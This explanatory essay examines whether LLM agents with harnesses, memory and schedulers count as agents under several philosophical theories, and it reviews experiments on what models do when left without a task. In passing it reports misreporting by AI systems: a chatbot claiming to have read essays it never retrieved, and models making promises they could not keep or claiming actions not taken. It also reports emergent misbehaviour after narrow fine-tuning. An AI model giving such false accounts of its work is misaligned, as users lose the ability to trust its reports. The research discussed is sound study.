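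This reply is less helpful for long-running agents. In one run Li and colleagues examined, the harness replaced 1,450 messages with three, cutting the record from about 834,000 tokens to 7,800. Later calls could no longer use internal results from the deleted text, so only the words of the summary connected them to the earlier work. A scheduled job that starts a fresh session has even less connecting it to earlier work. If the agent is a virtual instance, the one that planned Friday's check on the invoice may be gone by Friday. A thread could survive if a stored note counts as taking over the conversation.

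Developers train a model to answer as a helpful assistant with a recognisable personality, and that character may appear in millions of conversations. This trained character would explain why a dot warns its owner about a clash. There is evidence that characters have some basis inside the model. Beckmann and Butlin describe experiments in which researchers trained models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the models began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, as if they had taken on a different character.

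*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) defends the idea that such characters could have minds, against Birch's view that they are illusions. But even a real character isn't enough for unprompted action. The same helpful assistant will never write first in a chatbot with no timer or tools. An unusual prompt can also make a model drop the character while the harness keeps running the model's tool calls.

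One answer is that the initiative belongs to the whole system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some agents keep their beliefs, desires and plans in files outside the language model. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town where a program stores each character's experiences and gives the important ones to the model, which writes a plan for the next day. Someone who looked only in the model's weights would not find the character's plans. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) argues that the more ways a system has to perceive and act, the less cautious we need to be in saying that it believes something. A simple chatbot, for example, can't check whether a pot is full of water.

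One problem with this candidate is deciding where the agent ends. The harness uses the owner's mailbox, the bank's records and perhaps the owner's approval, and it would be strange to count all of these as part of the agent. A reasonable boundary would include the stored notes, which the system uses to guide its later actions, and leave out the bank, which would keep the same records without the system. Some cases will still be unclear, as they are for companies and households.

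An agent can also keep working when its parts are replaced. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), researchers built an agent that plays a video game and reports bugs. They could change its model, or replace its Hermes harness with Codex while keeping the same tools, and it could still complete the game. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* takes instructions that would normally be code and writes them as text for a model to carry out. If a rule about when to send reminders moved from the code to the prompt in this way, and the reminders stayed the same, it would be odd to say that the initiative had moved to a different agent.

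The whole system is therefore the best candidate for the source of unprompted action, because only the whole system can both begin the work and carry it out. The model may still explain most of what the system chooses to do, just as an accountant's training explains what she notices in a ledger. Gardner and Baulin would still object that such a system has no goals apart from its prompts. Whether that objection holds depends on what agency requires.

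Asking the system which of these it is wouldn't settle the question, because developers can train it to give a particular answer. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with different things, such as their weights, a single instance or a whole deployment with its tools. The models trained to identify with the deployment brought up tools in 39% to 92% of responses when they had a chance to shape their successors, compared with 2% to 15% for the same models without that training.

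## By which philosophical standards is such a system an agent?

Gardner and Baulin's objection, that a harnessed model has no goals apart from its prompts, matters a great deal on some theories of agency and hardly at all on others. Some philosophers count a system as an agent if describing it in terms of goals explains what it does, wherever the goals came from. Others ask whether a reason caused an action, whether anything guided it and whether it belonged to a plan. A third group starts from bacteria, which it counts as agents because their activity keeps them alive.

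### Predicting a system from its goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described how to apply interpretationism, the theory behind the argument about Marion Starlight. An observer who takes what he called the intentional stance works out what a system ought to believe, given what it has been able to find out, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. This isn't always the best way to make a prediction, since anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from its design, without considering beliefs or wants.

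In the invoice example, the agent searched by number and found nothing. Someone who assumed that it wanted to find the payment, and that it now believed the number was missing from the records, would expect it to search again, probably by amount, date or name.

Dennett's intentional stance can be read in weaker and stronger ways. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what the system is really like. But List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes a later statement by Dennett that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from this stance is an intentional system by definition. On that reading, a harnessed model really is an intentional system if its owner can predict it in this way.

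List sets three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals on the basis of its beliefs and desires. It must have more than one course of action open to it. And it must have causal control, so that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. Only the first condition is about being an agent, but List thinks any intentional agent also meets the second, because we explain a choice by supposing that someone had several options, compared them in the light of a goal and took one.

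Computers seem to have no alternative actions, since the exact state of the machine may determine what happens next. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose we say only that an assistant has found an overdue invoice and that its owner wants the money. Many exact machine states fit that description, and some lead to sending a reminder while others lead to asking the owner. At that level of description, both actions are possible, even if each machine state allows only one.

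Causal control depends on two claims about what would happen in other circumstances. Suppose a dot drafts a missing invoice because its notes record that its owner wants prompt payment. The goal has control if the dot would not have drafted the invoice without it, and would draft one again with the same goal in similar circumstances. The comparison of two freelancers, one of whom wanted to delay income until April, would test whether the goal has control. A tiny change to one of the billions of numbers in the computation would usually not alter the draft, so the goal explains the draft better than the numbers do.

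### Thermostats, chess computers and a very large table

The usual objection to this approach is that it counts too many things as agents, such as McCarthy's thermostat. Gardner and Baulin point out that some broad formal definitions of an agent may even include soap bubbles.

List would exclude both thermostats and chess computers by requiring that a description in terms of choices explain the system clearly better than any other. A temperature and a switch are enough to explain a thermostat. He suggests that a chess program is just a rule that takes each position on the board to the next. This works less well, because nobody can write that rule out position by position, and the short way to state it is that the program picks the move with the highest score, which again describes the program as having a goal. List mentions this possibility in a footnote. If it is right, chess computers are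 agents of a very narrow sort, and a harnessed model differs from them mainly in how many situations the description covers.

A different worry comes from a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some length and looks up the next one. The machine would be a kind of encyclopaedia, yet we could predict its behaviour very well by taking the intentional stance. No real system could work this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens, and although most are gibberish, there would still be far too many sensible ones to store. But if such a machine is conceivable and isn't an agent, then being predictable from the intentional stance isn't enough to make something an agent.

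List's view deals with this better than Dennett's definition does. List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He takes agency to be a real feature of the system that doesn't depend on the observer. Because evidence can mislead, someone who accepts his view could open Block's machine, find only a lookup table and withdraw the judgement that it is an agent.

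Evidence from inside language models is less clear. List cites a 2023 study by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models encode where places are and when events happened, and that these encodings hold up when the prompt is reworded. This suggests that models have something that could function as beliefs. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that beliefs can be much harder to ascribe to language models than to people or animals. A change of context easily alters what a model seems to believe, and models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A bookkeeper who is told that customers may now pay in cheese will assume it's a joke, but a model might play along, and its next few outputs wouldn't show whether it believed the claim.

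A harness helps to some extent, because tool results and stored notes keep bringing the same facts back into the prompt. But Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that even with memory and tools, language model agents remain stateless underneath and sensitive to wording, which undermines the case for calling them agents. If a system does behave that erratically, the intentional stance will predict it badly, and interpretationists should hesitate to call it an agent. Whether it does has to be measured for each system, and the answer may change as models improve.

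*AI Wellbeing* reviews several theories of belief and desire and finds that almost all of them, not just interpretationism, suggest that language agents can have both. One is dispositionalism. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A dot that keeps looking for unbilled work, and drafts an invoice whenever it finds some, has such a disposition. Some dispositionalists also require dispositions to have conscious experiences, which would rule out any system that has none.

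Under these theories, acting unprompted makes little difference to whether a system is an agent. In List's view, a system that waits for prompts can be an agent while it works and on standby the rest of the time, a bit like a hibernating animal. A chatbot might therefore be an agent while it answers, and its new name for Robespierre is some evidence that it is. List thinks the capacity for initiative comes in degrees, depending on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance.

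### Acting for a reason

Philosophers of action usually begin by asking what distinguishes a single act, such as an accountant sending a reminder, from something that happens to her, such as a sneeze.

Donald Davidson's answer was that the accountant sends the reminder for a reason. As Fourie summarises the theory, a reason is a belief paired with a favourable attitude, and it both makes sense of the action and causes it. The accountant wants the customer to pay and believes a reminder will help. The causal part matters because she might have that wish and belief but send the reminder for another reason, such as to annoy a customer she dislikes.

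*Active Inference* (2026) also requires that an AI system's beliefs and desires cause its behaviour as well as fit it. A model can write a convincing reason for almost any output, so its own explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Changing the facts is a better test. If an agent sends a reminder and explains that invoice 1052 is overdue, we can run it again with the due date moved to next month. If the agent still sends the reminder, the stated reason probably wasn't the cause.

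An agent that passed this test for many actions would meet the causal half of Davidson's account. That would leave open whether a goal in its notes counts as an attitude and a date in its records as a belief. Davidson thought that the best interpretation of what people say and do settles what they believe and want. His theory therefore adds a causal requirement to something like the intentional stance.

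Davidson also saw that having the right cause isn't enough to make a movement intentional. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip. His belief and desire cause the movement, but he doesn't drop the man on purpose.

Harry Frankfurt argued in a 1978 paper that what matters is whether a person guides the movement while it is going on, and that it was a mistake to look for the answer in earlier causes. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the wheel or the pedals for a minute because she is happy with the speed and direction. She is still driving, since she would step in if the car began to drift. The climber had no such control over his hands.

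A chatbot guides very little by this standard. It can change course within a reply, because each new token depends on those before it, but after sending the reply it can't find out that the advice went wrong unless the user reports it. In an agent loop, the result of each action returns to the model, and the next output can correct it. This works only while the loop keeps running. When Kimi K3's image editor hung in the PI harness, nothing guided the work, whereas openJiuwen's timeout returned control to the model.

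A thermostat also corrects errors, so guidance must involve more than that. Frankfurt noted that a person's pupils adjust purposefully to light, but that a mechanism inside the person guides the adjustment, rather than the person. He didn't require deliberation, since he was willing to say that a spider guides its own legs. The timeout resembles the pupil because it is a fixed part with one job, and a thermostat has nothing beyond such a part. The model's recovery took account of the task, the error and the state of the image, which looks more like guidance by the whole system.

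### Can a stored plan commit an agent?

Guidance concerns an action already under way, whereas Michael Bratman's planning theory (1987) concerns how people organise their actions over days and months. On this theory, an intention differs from a desire because it settles what to do. An accountant may want to finish the accounts on Friday and also to attend a training course that day, but she can't sensibly intend both.

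*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists what intentions do on Bratman's view. If an accountant intends to finish on Friday, she has a problem to solve, such as how to get the bank statements by Thursday. Her intention also works as a "screen of admissibility" for other plans, so she turns down a course that would keep her from finishing. She keeps track of whether she is succeeding. She doesn't have to intend every side effect she expects, such as a late train home. Ferreira explains that intentions serve to spare people from reconsidering every possible action at every moment.

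If an assistant's notes contain the line "On Friday, check whether 1052 is paid," that reads like an intention, but so does the detective's sentence about searching the house. Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences can have their ordinary meaning without any intention behind them. In its main example, from 2025, ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it would judge her essays by reading them, and later that it had read "every word", although it had not retrieved them.

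The same promise can also be worthless from one system and reliable from another. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) define an empty commitment as a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is empty from a chatbot that runs only when the user writes. They gave models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. The models had no tools, basic tools, or basic tools plus a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to staff. With no tools and no information about what the software could do, four small open models failed in 45.9% of responses, either by making empty promises or by claiming to have done something they hadn't. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4%, because it usually declined or asked a question.

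A model with a scheduler can keep the promise, but only if it uses the scheduler. Every model that Tang and colleagues tested made some promises without the tool call needed to keep them. When the small models had no way to carry out the request, telling them what their software could do cut failures nearly in half. It made no difference when they had a scheduler.

Bratman's screen requires that a plan rule something out. Scheduling a check doesn't meet this requirement, because it only ensures that the matter comes up again, as an alarm clock could. Suppose the assistant has noted that it will send this customer one combined reminder on Friday, and on Wednesday a heartbeat finds the unpaid invoice. We can run the Wednesday heartbeat once with the note and once without it. If the assistant waits when it has the note but sends a reminder when it doesn't, the stored plan has constrained a later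 choice. If it sends the reminder both times, the note hasn't constrained that choice.

The nearest large experiment gives a mixed answer. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix faults in real programs. The standard prompt gave them a plan with four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the fault, repair it and test the repair. No code enforced the plan. To score how closely an agent followed it, the researchers multiplied three fractions and took the cube root:

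compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of phases the agent carried out, and order is the share it carried out in the right sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, repairs it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives about 0.63 overall.

Removing the plan lowered every model's success rate, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the plan least closely. But the agents also overrode the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the fault on easy problems and kept closer to the plan on hard ones. When Liu and colleagues changed the plan to put reproduction after the repair, Devstral-small still reproduced the fault first. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success rates, probably because an instruction at the top of the record loses influence as the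 record grows.

Bratman could accept some of this, since sensible people drop plans that don't suit the situation. Needing a reminder every five steps seems harder to reconcile with his account, although people also use diaries to keep track of their plans. The researchers and the harness supplied the plans, so the experiment measures how far written instructions constrain a model, not how well an agent keeps to its own resolutions. The four models are also much weaker than those in the always-on assistants of late 2026.

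There is some evidence that models have plans internally as well as in the text they write. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looked for internal states that represent sub-goals while a model writes code. Inserting such a state into a separate run with a different request could reveal what the model was going to do in many different situations. Such a state resembles an intention more closely than a sentence in a novel does. But these states belong to a particular computation, so a commitment that has to last from Monday to Friday depends on a stored note.

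A plan stored outside the head can be as good as one kept inside it. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares GPT to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain the agency that amnesia took from him. His notes work because he lets them determine what he does next. A stored plan commits an agent loop in the same way, to the extent that it constrains later model calls, which will vary between systems. The paper still denies that language models are agents, on the grounds that they lack something that even Leonard has.

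### The biological objection

Their argument rests on a theory from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). The paper reviews earlier definitions and finds a common core: an agent is a system that does something by itself, in an environment, according to goals or norms. It turns this into three conditions, all of which a bacterium meets when it swims towards sugar.

Individuality means that a system's own activity sets the boundary between it and its surroundings. A bacterium meets this condition because its chemistry builds the membrane around it, and the membrane keeps the chemistry going. A desk, a lamp and a computer do not, since they make up a workplace only because someone finds it useful to group them. *Agency in the Age of AI* (2025) observes that planning theory has largely taken this condition for granted. Bratman was writing about people, whose boundaries are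 rarely in doubt, but Chalmers's list of candidates showed that there is plenty of doubt about where a harnessed model ends.

Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the source of what it does. Using one's own energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistics about what influences what won't do either, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way for nearly the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues settle on modulation, the ability to change the conditions of one's exchange with the world. In their notation:

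dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

Δp = H(S), for a period T

S is the state of the system and E is the state of the environment. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each affect the other. In the third, the system changes p, which is part of the conditions Q, for a while. The diver does this by jumping. Her muscles take her from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down.

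The remaining condition, normativity, requires a standard of success and failure that comes from the system's need to maintain itself. A planet can't fail to obey gravity, but a bacterium that swims away from its food is doing badly by a standard that comes from its own chemistry. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they serve no norm of hers, so they aren't actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the norm comes from the kitten's need, but the activity comes from the mother, so the warming isn't the kitten's action.

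Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that a network of habits or social processes might also qualify. Each process in the network would have to depend on others and run down without them.

Barandiaran and Almendros find that ChatGPT fails on individuality, because people build and maintain it and it isn't clear whether the system is the weights, the text or the hardware. It also fails on normativity, because its goals come from outside, through an error measure that developers chose, and it faces no risk of falling apart if it does badly. It partly fails on asymmetry, because it produces output only in response to a prompt. They prefer to call it a "library-that-talks", which puts it very close to an encyclopaedia. They accept that language models could easily count as agents under theories that define a mind as anything that processes information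 in the right way.

They also consider agents built around language models, with five additions: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and cooperation between several agents. They grant that these additions let a model partly escape its reactive nature by changing what steers its behaviour. Timers and outside events, which aren't among the five, further weaken the point about reactivity because they let an always-on assistant act without waiting for its user. The assistant can also change the conditions of its own interaction with the world, for example by scheduling a check for Friday.

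A plain heartbeat is weaker evidence of agency than the Friday check. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a system is acting when a local mechanism inside it merely goes off, and they treat any part that follows a fixed rule regardless of the rest of the system as an outside constraint. A 30-minute timer is such a part, whereas the system set the Friday check in response to what it had found. The trigger question, one of the four about initiative, therefore matters more here than for an accountant who opens the ledger because it is Monday.

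Barandiaran and Almendros write that language models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them to look, but this is out of date. In the runs that Li and colleagues read, models began nearly all recoveries from errors without prompting from the harness. But those errors were in a task that someone else had set, so the finding has no bearing on the condition about upkeep.

The always-on assistant meets the upkeep standard no better than the chatbot does. If a dot overlooks a missing invoice, its owner loses money and the dot keeps running as before. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) similarly concludes that persistent personal agents take part in conversation but have no body and are not precarious, meaning that their continued existence is not at risk. According to *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reinforcement learning captures part of what is missing, because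 the system evaluates its behaviour through its own experience. A deployed assistant with fixed weights no longer learns this way, though it may still check its work against the task.

Engineers might be able to build in something closer to the precariousness of living things. Suppose an assistant had to pay for its own model calls out of fees it earned, and stopped when the money ran out. Finding an unpaid invoice would then help keep it running. But people would still maintain the servers, and the weights and notes could sit unchanged on a disk for years, whereas a bacterium that stops working falls apart. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* describes an artificial system that meets engineered versions of its conditions, including precariousness, so this difference may not be permanent.

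The importance given to upkeep is open to question, since an accountant doesn't chase invoices to stay alive. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that people also maintain identities made of habits, and that their own wish to write a good paper is part of such an identity. A model has something like habits too, but they don't depend on use, because its weights are the same after a million invoices as after none. This is a good reason to think that a model has nothing at stake in its work, but a weaker reason to deny that the system acts, because something can do a job for a purpose without having a stake in the result.

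### The standards side by side

The table applies each standard to four systems. The harnessed model is one with tools, stored notes and a scheduler.

| Standard | Encyclopaedia | Thermostat | Chatbot | Harnessed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | No | Only trivially | Yes, for short stretches | Yes, over whole tasks |
| Three conditions for free will | No | No, a simpler explanation works | Arguable while it is answering | Plausible while it is working |
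| Acting for a reason | No | No | Arguable, for what it writes | Yes, if its goals and records count as attitudes and beliefs |
| Guidance | No | Corrects errors, but by one fixed mechanism | Only within a reply | Yes, as long as results come back |
| Planning | No | No | Within a conversation | Partly, if stored plans constrain later choices |
| Individuality | No | No | No | No |
| Interactional asymmetry | No | No, its rule is fixed | Very little | Partly, and more if it sets its own triggers |
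| Norms from its own upkeep | No | No | No | No |

Adding the harness changes the verdicts on guidance, planning and interactional asymmetry. It also strengthens the case under the intentional stance, the three conditions and Davidson's account of reasons, because there is more behaviour to explain and more of it has effects. It does not change the verdicts on individuality and upkeep.

Most of these changes come from tools, memory and feedback, which a programming agent has even if it only works on request. Being able to start without a user matters in two rows, planning and asymmetry. It matters for planning because an agent that doesn't run on Friday can't keep a promise about Friday. For asymmetry, a trigger that the agent set for itself counts for more than a timer that goes off every half-hour regardless.

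## What do models do when they are given no task?

How people spend their free time shows something about what they want. A harnessed model rarely has free time, because its owner has given it a task or its developer has given it a standing aim, such as looking for ways to help. It is therefore easy to attribute everything it does to somebody else's goals. Since 2025, several researchers have taken the task away, left the agent loop running and recorded what happened.

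### Borrowed goals

Gardner and Baulin objected that these systems have no goals apart from their prompts. A broader version also covers training. Even when no user has asked for anything, a programmer has written the standing instructions and a company has chosen which outputs to reward. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent that sets its own tasks, but they accept that its goals are "always constrained by its implementation or system prompt". If a goal that we can trace to someone else doesn't count as the system's own, then such a system has no goals of its own.

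The usual reply is that people would fail this test too. Evolution gave us a taste for sugar, and parents and schools gave us many of our other wants. A father who badly wants a musician in the family may raise a daughter who loves the violin, and the love is still hers. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider makes a similar point about whether models have experiences in his lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026). He calls the charge that models merely imitate their training data "one competing explanation, not a proof of absence". Likewise, showing that training produced a goal doesn't show that the model lacks it.

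Acting unprompted doesn't by itself show that a model has a goal. A man who hums whenever his hands are idle has a habit of his own, but he isn't trying to achieve anything by it. If someone interrupts him, he won't look for a quieter room, whereas someone who wants to play the violin will borrow another if hers breaks.

We can test whether a tendency comes from the prompt or from the model by giving several models the same prompt, and then rewording the prompt. To tell whether the tendency is a goal or a habit, we can block it and see whether the system tries another way or comes back to it later.

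### Eighteen runs without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from four companies in a loop with no task. In each cycle the model could call tools before writing a closing text, which the harness passed to the next cycle as a private note from the agent to itself. The agent's only tools let it save, search and delete entries in a lasting memory and send messages to the operator, who answered but did not normally start a conversation.

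Each model had three runs of ten cycles. Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

| Model | Built a project | Experimented on its own thinking | Theorised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One of the o3 runs set out to build a knowledge base and soon chose ants as its subject. Ants lay scent trails that attract other ants, and some computer programs find short routes by copying this. The agent proposed adding a scent that repels, to mark bad routes, and wrote out an algorithm. It then worked out when the algorithm would be stable in a tiny example with two routes, planned a test and wrote a simulation in Python, but had no way to run it. In the last cycle it went through the code line by line, found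 four bugs and planned to fix them.

In one run, a Gemini agent tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator about predictability, but it read its stored notes instead. It recorded the failure and the next time predicted only the type of action. In another run, an Opus agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and applied it to itself. By the tenth cycle it had moved on to the idea that its exchange with the operator might mean more because the exchange would end.

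The models also differed in how many messages they sent the operator, from 8.3 per run for Sonnet to 0.7 for o3. No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities or tried to continue past the end of its session. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design, and does not claim that any of the models is self-aware.

### How unprompted were they?

The agents had no task, but their prompt described each of them as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the sentence "All activity must originate from you." Doing nothing would have gone against these instructions, so we can't learn from the experiment whether a model becomes active when nobody asks it to. The prompt also included the sentence "You exist in cycles", which could easily lead a model to philosophise. The harness called the model again after every cycle, whatever the model had written.

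The operator also had some influence. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that it was there to explore freely. The Opus agent turned to the subject of endings after the operator mentioned being mortal.

Prompts meant to leave an agent free often contain suggestions. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world whose default prompt gives each agent "no set goal" but then suggests exploring, surviving, cooperating, competing and fighting. The paper also tests a version without this passage, which is a better baseline for studying goals because the agent receives only the rules of the world and a list of possible actions.

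All six of Szeider's models had the same prompt, however. The prompt may explain why they kept busy and why several wrote about their own existence, but it can't explain why Opus did so in every run and GPT-5 in none.

With only three runs per model, the matches could have been luck. Szeider set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, between 0 and 0.2. At 0 a model nearly always picks the likeliest token, so repeated runs tend to look alike, and three matching runs are weaker evidence than they would be at a higher setting. But Grok ran at 0 and showed a different pattern each time, so the low setting didn't force the runs to match. If we shuffled the 18 labels at random among the six models, three or more models would get three identical labels only about 1.2% of the time. So the models probably do differ, but three runs under one prompt can't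 establish how reliably.

### Calculators and palindromes

Nachkov and colleagues' agent used Qwen3-4B, a very small open model. At the start of each run, it wrote itself a task, worked on it in an ordinary agent loop and saved notes to a file for later runs. Over several runs without human guidance, it chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising square numbers.

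The tasks on the list are typical of a beginners' programming course, and the researchers point out that such tasks are common in training data. The agent solved them very well, but it was bad at choosing them. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it proposed the same one again. It looked at nearby files only when the system prompt encouraged this, and then it often read the same ones repeatedly. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent chose a different task on the next run, but it hadn't saved the advice and the effect soon wore off.

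The search view would predict this, since the model is prompted for a task and supplies a typical one. Together AI's *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026) reports similar behaviour without an agent loop, using nearly empty prompts that mentioned no topic. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS tended to produce programming and mathematics, Llama leaned towards literature, DeepSeek often wrote religious text, and Qwen tended to write multiple-choice questions. These tendencies are distinctive, but they don't show that the models want to write these things.

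Nachkov and colleagues blame the training rather than the type of system. Developers train models to solve tasks and have probably never trained them to choose tasks, and the researchers see no reason why reinforcement learning couldn't teach this too. If it did, the objection about borrowed goals would still apply in a new form, because the developers would have decided what counts as a good choice.

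### Claude in conversation with itself

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (May 2025), a report on pre-release tests, describes conversations between two instances of Claude Opus 4 with no task and no human taking part. Each began with an open prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of them, the instances soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every one of 200 such conversations, about 96 times on average. The instances then moved on to effusive gratitude, and by the thirtieth turn most were exchanging spiritual poetry, emoji or blank space, with 2,725 spiral emoji in one transcript.

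Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and says it did not deliberately train for it. Kyle Fish, who ran the experiments, said in Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* that basically all the conversations followed this course, though the details varied.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers a simpler explanation for this strong tendency than a desire on Claude's part. Training gave Claude a friendly, open-minded character with a slight bias towards such subjects, and the bias accumulates when two copies answer each other. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the one before, the seventh would be less than twice as effusive as the first, but the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive.

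A variation on the experiment supports this explanation. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually with some philosophy and thanks but before any bliss. If they had been aiming for bliss, we would expect them to continue until they reached it. This suggests that conversations can tend towards bliss without the instances trying to get there.

Even in automated tests that gave Claude a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one, it drifted into the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time.

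Anthropic repeated the experiment for its system card on Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), with 200 conversations per model. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. The bliss ending occurred in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and 55% ended with the two instances repeatedly discussing their inability to stop.

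So what looked like a deep feature of Claude disappeared within a few versions. This doesn't prove that the tendency was shallow in the models that had it, because a new version is more like a related model than a later stage of the same one. Stronger evidence comes from some conversations in the card where the instances began by inventing a small task to do together, but dropped it within a few turns and carried on with no apparent purpose. Anthropic reports a general "lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective", and leaves open whether the differences between models are personalities or just trained habits of style.

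Mythos Preview did better when a user repeatedly sent it only the word "hi". After about seven confused turns, it usually began a story and continued it for 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes at round-numbered turns. In one conversation, according to the model's own summary, it planned a haiku for turn 15, a screenplay for turn 20 and a "Transcendence" ceremony for turn 50, which took place at turn 49. The user had not asked for a story, and a plan made early in the conversation seems to have shaped what the model wrote dozens of turns later. But the user kept sending messages, and each called for some kind of reply.

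### An office with nothing to do

In the largest experiment of this kind so far, *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave models realistic work but no instruction to do it. The work came in folders of records for four public services, including a city budget and a hospital's staffing plan. Each folder contained things that needed attention, such as pending reviews and gaps in the data. In 1,800 runs of up to 50 turns, ten models received one of three open prompts, such as "Do what you want", and could read and write files, run simple code, or stop.

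In 80.3% of these runs, the model wrote no file and continued until it reached the limit. It nearly always read the records, often several times, but produced a document or set itself a task in only 18.7% of runs. When the prompt asked for a short summary of the files, the model produced something in 86% of runs.

This result is a useful corrective to Szeider's study, in which the agents were busy but the prompt demanded activity. However, most of the ten models were small or old, and they had no way to ask anyone a question. In about a third of the open runs, the model wrote that it needed an instruction, and in a real office it might have emailed someone to ask for one. Nothing happened in the folders either, so the experiment didn't test how well the models respond to events.

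The results are also better evidence than Szeider's on the question about prompts. What a model tends to do seems to come from the model itself, but how often it does it depends heavily on the wording. Gemma produced nothing in any run, while Apertus produced something in 90% of runs, although over half of its runs left only boilerplate. The ranking of the models was similar in an empty folder (a correlation of 0.79), and a repeat of part of the experiment gave nearly the same ranking (0.85). Kozachek and Srivastava also tried four rewordings of the prompt with two of the models. Each model kept to its usual sort of output, but the rates varied widely, and Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of runs depending on the wording.

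Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies. In Szeider's loop, it investigated its own thinking or its own nature in every run and wrote to the operator more than any other model did. In the office, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped, in one case at the ninth turn. Both prompts said it could do what it wanted. It had up to 50 turns in the office and a place to write, so it could have acted on any standing wish to investigate itself there, but it usually finished early.

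Agents may behave differently over longer periods. *OpenLife* (2026) follows six agents that ran continuously and talked to people and to one another on the chat service Discord. Messages that answered no one gradually came to outnumber replies. The measure is rough, because it counts a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes, so a slow reply would also count. The agents also developed different concerns, which the paper describes as "not a stable personality".

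*OpenLife* comes close to the imagined assistant that has to pay for its own model calls. Its agents had almost no way to earn money and weren't yet good at sustained work of their own, so the researchers kept them going with a basic income of $15 a day. Fortune (2026) reports on another experiment, in which several simulated societies each ran on a single model and one ran on a mixture. Agents running on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes in 15 days, while proposals among those running on Claude had a 98% approval rate. The society running on GPT-5-mini recorded only two crimes but lasted seven days, because its agents neglected their own survival. Survival is the goal we would most expect a living thing to have without being told, and the agents running on this small model, at least, lacked it.

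### Measuring goal-directedness

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to measure directly how strongly a model pursues a goal, separately from its ability, by estimating how fully it uses the abilities it has. Suppose a model finds the right payment 95% of the time and writes a correct reminder 95% of the time when given each job alone. If it used both abilities fully, it should manage the combined job about 90% of the time. If it manages only 60%, a lack of either skill doesn't explain the shortfall. Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed.

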